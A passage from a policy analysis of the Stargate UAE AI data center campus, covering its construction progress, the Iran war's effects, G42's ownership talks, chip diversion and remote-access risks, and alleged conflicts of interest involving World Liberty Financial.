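Most of the construction record comes from the companies and their investors. In late 2025 G42 said the first 200 megawatts were on track for handover in 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *G42's 1GW Stargate UAE AI Infrastructure Cluster Nears 2026 Completion Milestone*. In December Khaldoon Al Mubarak, who heads Mubadala, the sovereign wealth fund that part-owns G42, gave a target of the third quarter of 2026. He said 5,000 workers were on the site and builders had poured more than 100,000 cubic meters of concrete, according to Kamel's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*.

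Al Mubarak also said the UAE then had only a "couple of thousand" chips. This seems inconsistent with Microsoft's figures, since 21,500 A100 equivalents would be nearly 7,000 chips even if they were all H100s. He may not have been counting chips that American companies own.

By June 2026 the target had slipped to "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The third quarter ended without an announced opening, and on October 26 EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still said the 200 megawatts were expected to operate in 2026.

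Independent evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks large AI data centers using satellite images, company disclosures and data on chip availability. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, land clearing for two buildings began on June 9, 2025. By November 16, 2025, both buildings were partly complete, and there was no clear sign of others. The newest image on the page is from that date, although Epoch last updated the page a year later.

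Epoch projects that the two buildings will reach 200 megawatts on December 1, 2026. It bases this on a comparison with a similar data center in Ajman, another emirate, which was running more than a year late and was due to finish in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster, so Epoch expected them to finish together. The estimate is reasonable, but it relies on a single view of the site from before the war. Epoch lists the current operating capacity as zero.

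No public source appears to confirm that the first 200 megawatts were running by early December 2026. The closest evidence is a November 2 announcement that Abu Dhabi was using OpenAI's models to help check permit applications. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the models run on GPUs in data centers inside the UAE, but does not say that Stargate UAE is one of those data centers. Microsoft's data centers in the country were already serving OpenAI models a year earlier.

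Epoch's median estimate for the full gigawatt is January 2028. G42's estimate is later; it said in October 2025 that the full gigawatt would take three years.

### The Iran war

In February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against Gulf states that host American forces. Attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate UAE as a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. These details come from a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Two people confirmed to Reuters that the Stargate site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts US troops and which Iran has targeted. There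 appears to be no public report of a strike on the site.

Building continued, with measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) in the Saudi business newspaper Al Eqtisadiah. But the UAE was reconsidering the rest of the campus. Reuters' sources, including a US official and industry executives, said the first phase would stay in place with added protection, while the remaining capacity would probably be spread over several sites in the country. Officials were considering underground halls, interceptors for drones and missiles, and mountain facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's specifics were under "continuous review".

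The security conditions of 2025 were meant to prevent diversion and misuse, and chips destroyed by a missile don't help China. The war matters more for its indirect effects on enforcement, because a network of sites, some of them underground, is harder to inspect than one 10-square-mile campus. Outside observers such as Epoch would also see less, because satellite images show little of a data center inside a mountain.

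The war also changed the reason for releasing chips, since BIS eased the controls in July 2026 partly because the UAE had supported Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Sheikh Tahnoon and other Emirati officials had approached the White House directly after the operation began. They pointed to India, which had gained trade benefits after becoming a major US defense partner. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that helping against Iran does not show that the UAE can keep a data center secure.

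Sobolik's objection seriously weakens the campus as a test of whether security commitments can earn access. If the US had eased controls only after a year of clean audits, the decision would be evidence that they can. As it is, G42 might have received the same treatment with a worse security record, or been refused it in peacetime with the same record. The US is probably also more reluctant to cut off chips over a breach because it relies on the UAE as a wartime partner.

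### G42's ownership

G42's license-free access expires in April 2027, and the company has been exploring ways to keep it. According to The Jerusalem Post, the Wall Street Journal reported in July 2026 that Emirati officials had indicated a plan for G42 to become a US company owned mainly by American investors. In September Bloomberg reported exploratory talks about selling a majority stake in G42 to American companies. According to TNW's summary of the Bloomberg story, another option was a new entity in the United States, and G42 had made no final decision. G42 declined to comment on the talks.

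No sale or restructuring appears to have followed by early December, and G42 has kept making long commitments. On November 2, its subsidiary Inception42 signed a five-year agreement with OpenAI to bring OpenAI's models to Emirati government bodies, businesses and schools. The agreement would run more than four years past the expiry date. Either G42 expects to keep its access, or it believes the chips already in the country will be enough for this work.

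If the reports are accurate, the talks are the best available evidence that the US still has leverage. A company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser would hardly consider giving up majority control unless it needed future chips and took the deadline seriously.

### The $1.4 trillion pledge

In March 2025, the UAE pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. That averages $140 billion a year, about a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output of roughly $540 billion. According to Wccftech's *200MW of US-UAE’s Jointly Planned 5GW AI Campus Is Coming Online Soon*, the pledge covers AI infrastructure, energy and manufacturing. The Emirati claim to be ahead of schedule is hard to assess because there appears to be no published schedule or itemized list of what the UAE has spent.

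Individual deals are easier to find than totals. The Dubai property company Damac has secured land and power capacity in the United States worth $12 billion, part of a planned $20 billion investment, Semafor reported in January 2026. Even the full $20 billion would be less than 1.5% of the pledge, and it is unclear whether a private developer's spending counts toward it. Emirati funds were already investing heavily in the United States before 2025, so a fair accounting would have to separate new money from investments they would have made anyway.

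Microsoft said it would have spent just over $7.3 billion in the UAE by the end of 2025: $1.5 billion on its stake in G42, more than $4.6 billion on data centers, and more than $1.2 billion on operating costs. A similarly short breakdown would be enough for spending in the opposite direction, from the UAE to the US.

Peng Xiao said in November 2025 that G42 would "continue to match" in the US what it builds in the UAE, Varma reported. That means 200 megawatts for the first phase, but neither G42 nor the two governments appear to have said which American data centers count toward that total.

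## The criticisms, the replies and the evidence for each

Nobody appears to have publicly documented a breach of the security conditions on US chips in the UAE. Critics and defenders of the deals disagree about how reassuring that is, partly because they disagree about whether a breach would become known.

### Diversion

Republicans and Pentagon officials, as well as Democrats, had doubts about G42. In *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025), Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein reported that some Pentagon officials did not expect G42 to separate fully from China. John Moolenaar, the top Republican on the House Select Committee on China, wanted "verifiable guardrails" before any more agreements went ahead. Critics feared that G42 would receive chips legally and pass some of them on.

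David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency at the time, thought chip smuggling was easy to prevent. AI hardware is "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase", he wrote, and a security agreement with a "trust but verify" approach would deal with the risk, according to The National's *Trump AI diplomacy*. He proposed sending someone to the data center to count the server racks. *AI Arrives In The Middle East* (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, also called the worry "overplayed", mainly because American cloud companies and firms close to them would run most of the chips.

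Sacks claimed that the hardware is too bulky to move unnoticed and that an inspector can confirm it has stayed where it should be. A case in Shanghai is strong evidence against the first claim. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a GB300 rack, which holds 72 GPUs and weighs more than 1.5 metric tons, was at a data center there. A Chinese company had pledged the rack as security for a $14 million loan, and the loan papers listed its serial number (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Reporters looked the number up in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. A second company had listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site.

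Gigabyte replied on November 30 that the rack was a sample it had shipped to a Malaysian customer in late 2025 under the required export license. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) points out that the company has not published the license or explained how the rack got from Malaysia to Shanghai. Malaysia was not in any country group for which the US then required licenses, so the license may have been Taiwanese. If it was American, this is the closest public parallel to the UAE arrangement, because a government approved a shipment to a known buyer and the hardware was in China about a year later.

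The Shanghai case is weaker evidence against Sacks's second claim, because no inspector is reported to have visited the Malaysian customer. In the UAE, G42's 35,000 approved processors would fill about 490 racks, which a small team could count in a day. The team would also need to check serial numbers, because a rack count would not reveal chips missing from inside. Software that reports a chip's location is less reliable than inspection. Patel and colleagues warn that anyone with physical access to a chip can make it report a false location, and they recommend unannounced visits.

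The US may not have the staff for this. The head of BIS said the agency's enforcement arm was understaffed, according to The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026). The proposed Chip Security Act would shift some of the work to companies by requiring them to verify that AI chips remain in authorized locations. The bill was still before Congress in April 2026, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

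No public case of diversion appears to involve the licensed UAE sites, which is mildly reassuring. There is some reason to expect this to continue, because a few large, well-known operators are easier to watch than the many small buyers and resellers that smuggled hardware tends to pass through. But the record is short, and diversion can take time to discover. G42's first shipment under the deals arrived in May 2026. The Shanghai rack took about a year to become public, and did so only because a borrower had described it to a bank.

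### Remote access

Counting racks does not reveal whether a Chinese company is renting chips that stay in Abu Dhabi. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on export controls in the Biden White House, warned in July 2026 that the UAE would become "a backdoor for China" (Eastland and King, *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales*, Bloomberg).

US law left Chinese companies considerable room to use UAE data centers. BIS announced in May 2025 that supplying chips to train AI models for Chinese companies could require a license, but only if the supplier knew or had reason to know that the models were for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). The policy did not cover a Chinese company training an ordinary commercial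 model. BIS had used individual export licenses to set tighter limits on Chinese use of UAE data centers, but those limits no longer apply, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

BIS's November 2026 control on remote access closes part of this gap. A Chinese company can still rent computing below the threshold, but that amounts to fewer than 200 GB300 processors (less than three racks), far too few to train a leading model.

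The control relies on operators knowing their customers, and the chip industry's record on this is poor. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, also made most of the silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips because it accepted orders from Sophgo, which Patel and colleagues describe as a shell company. More recently, Nvidia approved Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI chips, within four days of its creation, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It is now under US investigation and denies wrongdoing. Its founder has links to the Shanghai data center, although Bloomberg says it has no evidence that Megaspeed shipped Nvidia equipment there.

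| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Customer identity checks | A blacklisted firm, or one with a declared Chinese parent | A shell company that hides its owner |
| Usage monitoring | A jump in computing that suggests a large training run | The purpose of the work, or a job split among several accounts |
| Tamper-resistant logs | Later changes to the record of who used a cluster | A false identity given at sign-up |
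| Rack inspections | Missing hardware | All remote use |

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, note that US companies also have only a limited view of how customers use their chips. They still prefer American operators, because Washington has more ways to hold them to account. They oppose a complete ban on Chinese customers, since the US benefits when those customers depend on foreign cloud services, but would bar them from training advanced models or doing military or intelligence work. An operator could probably enforce the ban on training, because a large training run is conspicuous. The ban on military and intelligence work would be harder to enforce, because it depends on the customer's purpose, which operators can rarely see.

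G42 does the monitoring in its own clusters. *American National Security for Sale*, a partisan report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic staff, objects to this because G42 can shape the standards to suit its future chip purchases. How much this matters depends on whether G42 has really left China. Helberg told Congress he believed it had. He added that when Washington raised concerns about particular transactions involving China, "the UAE has worked to address those concerns". Combs reported him as saying that such concerns could apply to the "vast majority of US partners", including Canada.

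The Senate staff cite press reports that G42 moved its Chinese holdings to a new investment firm, and they see the move as an attempt to obscure its ties to China. G42's investment arm had held about $100 million of shares in ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, according to Il Foglio's *Trump lifts the ban on chip exports to the UAE* (2026). Helberg and the Senate staff could both be right if G42 itself has cut its ties while other Abu Dhabi investors hold the same Chinese assets.

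No public report appears to identify an unapproved user of the UAE clusters. The lack of such reports is weaker evidence than the lack of diversion cases, because reporters can't trace rented computing time by serial number as they could a chip.

### Location, leverage and the Chinese alternative

Some critics object to having the computing power in the UAE, even if no Chinese company ever uses it. Lennart Heim of RAND said in May 2025 that the finished campus would be bigger than all other major AI infrastructure projects announced by then. An unnamed US official said the most powerful training site of 2029 could be in the UAE. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* says that the Emirati government, an authoritarian monarchy, might return to Chinese suppliers or even try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to it.

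How serious this risk is depends on how many chips are exported. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought that exporting tens of thousands over two to three years would be manageable. They thought that exporting more than about 400,000 H100 equivalents in two years would put Emirati or Saudi companies on track to build data centers as large as the leading American ones. G42's November 2025 approval comes to about 135,000 H100 equivalents, or 270,000 if Commerce was counting two-GPU superchips. Both figures are below the 400,000 threshold, but the July 2026 rule then removed the limit. The threshold has probably risen since 2025, as the largest American clusters have grown.

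Defenders reply that Americans will stay in control, because Washington was to approve the operators and American companies were due to get four-fifths of the reported chip quota. Dividing the chips among companies does reduce the risk, since a government that seized several data centers would struggle to combine them for one large project. But this reply became weaker once G42 could buy chips without limit.

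If relations broke down and the US refused to export more chips, a company that was not expanding would not be hurt immediately. AI chips need replacing after three to five years, according to Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, so chips delivered in 2026 could work until 2029 or even 2031.

Critics and defenders also disagree about whether the campus takes computing power away from the United States. McGuire argues that it does, because chips are already in very short supply. Patel and colleagues argue that the deals add to the computing power available to American companies, because the Gulf offers electricity and capital that US builders lack. The disagreement is largely about which input is scarce. ChinaTalk's *About That AI Middle East Deal*, which is skeptical of the deals, explicitly assumes that the supply of advanced chips is essentially fixed and that big American companies can afford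 all of them. It concedes that Gulf money would matter much more if that were wrong. In July 2026 TSMC was warning that there was no immediate solution to the chip shortage, Il Foglio reported, so McGuire's argument seems stronger for now.

The war with Iran has made it less likely that the UAE will overtake the United States. Just Security published an estimate that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States, assuming a six-month construction delay, a 10% rise in non-computing construction costs, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of capital spending.

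Sacks's main argument for selling was that China would step in if the US refused. After meeting Sheikh Tahnoon, he wrote that the US was "no longer the only game in town". Public estimates of China's 2025 chip production do not support this argument at the scale of the campus. Just Security put the expected output that year of SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, at about 300,000 Ascend 910Bs and 100,000 of the newer 910Cs. That total of 400,000 is below the UAE's reported annual quota of 500,000 Nvidia chips, which are more powerful, and Chinese demand alone was likely to exceed SMIC's output. The first announced deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000.

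Even G42's much smaller approval would have been hard for Huawei to match. Huawei's 910C is rated at about 12,000 units of total processing performance, a fifth of a GB300 processor's rating. Replacing G42's 35,000 processors would have taken nearly 180,000 Huawei chips, well over a year's expected output. These production figures leave out any stock Huawei may have had of the silicon TSMC made for Sophgo. But Patel and colleagues, who support the deals, agree that Huawei lacked the capacity to sell Ascend chips abroad.

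More modest versions of the argument hold up better. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, says that earlier US restrictions gave Huawei an opening in the Gulf because the mere risk of delay led buyers to consider non-American suppliers. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that well-executed deals could tie the Gulf states to US technology and steer their capital toward American AI. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security made a general case for such partnerships in *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025). None of these arguments requires China to be able to equip a 5-gigawatt campus. They support selling some chips on firm conditions, but not letting G42 buy without limit. Chinese production has probably grown since 2025, so the threat of a Chinese alternative may carry more weight in future negotiations than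 it deserved in the first ones.

### World Liberty Financial and MGX

Critics see a conflict of interest because President Trump's family was making money from the same Emirati officials who wanted the chips. The events are fairly well documented, mostly by the press. On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon called Aryam Investment 1 bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. At least $31 million reportedly went to the family of Steve Witkoff, a co-founder of World Liberty and Trump's envoy to the Middle East. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, joined World Liberty's board. The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year later, after Commerce had approved G42's chips.

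In May 2025, the month of the campus agreement, World Liberty announced that MGX would invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer holds reserves to keep it worth one dollar, and the issuer can earn interest on those reserves. According to Senate Banking Democrats, Bloomberg calculated that a 4% yield on the $2 billion would earn $80 million a year, about $30 million of it for the Trump family. In July 2026, BIS exempted G42 from individual license requirements and promised to look favorably on applications involving MGX.

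The claim that the money influenced the policy is much less certain. The Senate Democrats' June 2026 staff report lists ten actions since Trump took office that benefited the UAE and says they "raise the possibility" of a "pay to play" scheme. The report is partisan and relies heavily on press reports, and some items on its list are stronger evidence than others. G42's chip approval directly benefited Sheikh Tahnoon's company. But the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule helped most of the world, and Nvidia had lobbied hard for it. Another item is G42's own announcement of its monitoring plans.

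Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the committee, called the July 2026 rule "corrupt". She said Trump had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty purchase, and demanded that Lutnick and Kessler testify. CNBC, which reported her remarks, also said that nothing in the rule showed that the World Liberty dealings had influenced it (*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, carried by ChinaTechNews, 2026). Trump has denied having a conflict of interest over his cryptocurrency gains, according to *Democrats prepare Trump financial investigations after $2.2 billion disclosure* (Deese, 2026).

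Helberg had already rejected the inference in February, when he told House Democrats that the US wanted to export AI chips anyway. TNW, which reported the exchange, noted that nobody had been found to have acted improperly. Some evidence supports Helberg. The Saudi company Humain received approval for the same number of chips on the same day as G42, and G42 waited six months for its approval, which would be surprising if Sheikh Tahnoon had paid for it.

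His answer works less well for the July 2026 rule, which came after he gave it. A general wish to export chips does not explain why BIS gave the UAE better terms than Saudi Arabia, or why it singled out MGX. The UAE's support in the war with Iran might explain the better terms, but Israel fought alongside the United States in that war and did not get the same upgrade, as Just Security observes. None of this shows that the World Liberty money influenced the rule. But BIS has published so little about its reasons that outsiders cannot rule that out, or easily tell whether officials judged G42's security on its merits.

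Congress may soon learn more. Democrats won the House on November 3, 2026, and Robert Garcia, who is due to chair its Oversight Committee, has promised to examine the Trump family's cryptocurrency deals. World Liberty and its Emirati investor are likely to come first, according to *'Lawyer up'* (Gioino, 2026). On November 18, Garcia released letters telling Trump's relatives and senior officials to preserve documents for investigations that begin in January 2027. A White House spokesperson warned Democrats against "sham investigations", and the White House counsel effectively dismissed their requests for the rest of the year because they are still in the minority, according to *US Democrats prepare probes into Trump family, administration* (The New Indian Express, 2026). From January, the committee can subpoena private companies as well as officials, so it could seek World Liberty's sale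 documents and any messages in which officials discussed the purchase and the chips together.
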